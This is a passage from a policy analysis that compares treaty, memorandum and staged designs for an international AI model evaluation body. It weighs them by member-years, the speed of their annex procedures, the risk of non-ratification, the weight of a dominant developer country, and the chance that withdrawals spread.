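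The interval may well be shorter than 12 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by independent experts, describes the best systems as improving significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. The four-month annex procedure is also ambitious. An evaluation body that copied the Montreal Protocol's two six-month waiting periods would need at least a year for each change, so its mandate would always be out of date.

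But giving outdated years no value is too harsh, because a body whose computing threshold is a few months old still tests most of the models it should. Members can also avoid much of the delay by letting the threshold fall automatically or letting the director change it within fixed limits. With yearly revisions, a treaty that has a two-month annex procedure would produce 87 current member-years after 15 years, compared with 70 for the memorandum. The speed of the annex procedure therefore deserves as much attention in the negotiations as the withdrawal clause.

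### What the sum leaves out

Member-years measure how many countries take part and for how long, but not what they can do together. Three institutes that test only downloadable models count the same as three that study unreleased models on a protected computer. If developers shared more because of a treaty's immunities, each treaty member-year would be worth more. For the treaty to match the memorandum after five years, its member-years would have to be worth about 56 percent more than the memorandum's. After fifteen years, they could be worth 19 percent less and the treaty would still match it, before any deduction for outdated rules.

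The treaty might also never enter into force. If the chance of that is 19 percent, its expected total after 15 years drops from 104 to 84, the same as the memorandum's. KEI's list of 50 treaties, which is not a random sample, included four that were not in force when it was compiled around 2012, and two of those have since entered into force. The staged design is safer here because its members can continue under the memorandum if the treaty fails, provided the memorandum does not expire first.

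The comparison changes more when members are unequal. Suppose one country has most of the developers, accounts for half the value of the body's work, and will sign a memorandum but never ratify a treaty. In units of equal value, the memorandum still produces 84 after 15 years, while the treaty falls to 52. The staged design falls to 62 if that country drops out at the conversion, but produces about 95 if the memorandum stays in force for that country alongside the treaty. Today that country would most likely be the US, so the drafters of a staged design should allow the memorandum to continue with countries that do not ratify.

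The formula also treats departures as independent. Schmidt mainly studied the first exit from each treaty because one departure makes others more likely, although von Borzyskowski and Vabulas do not find that exits usually spread. If they did spread, a small body would be hurt more than the averages indicate. Expected membership under the memorandum falls to five in less than nine years, and the remaining institutes might close the body long before the last one leaves.
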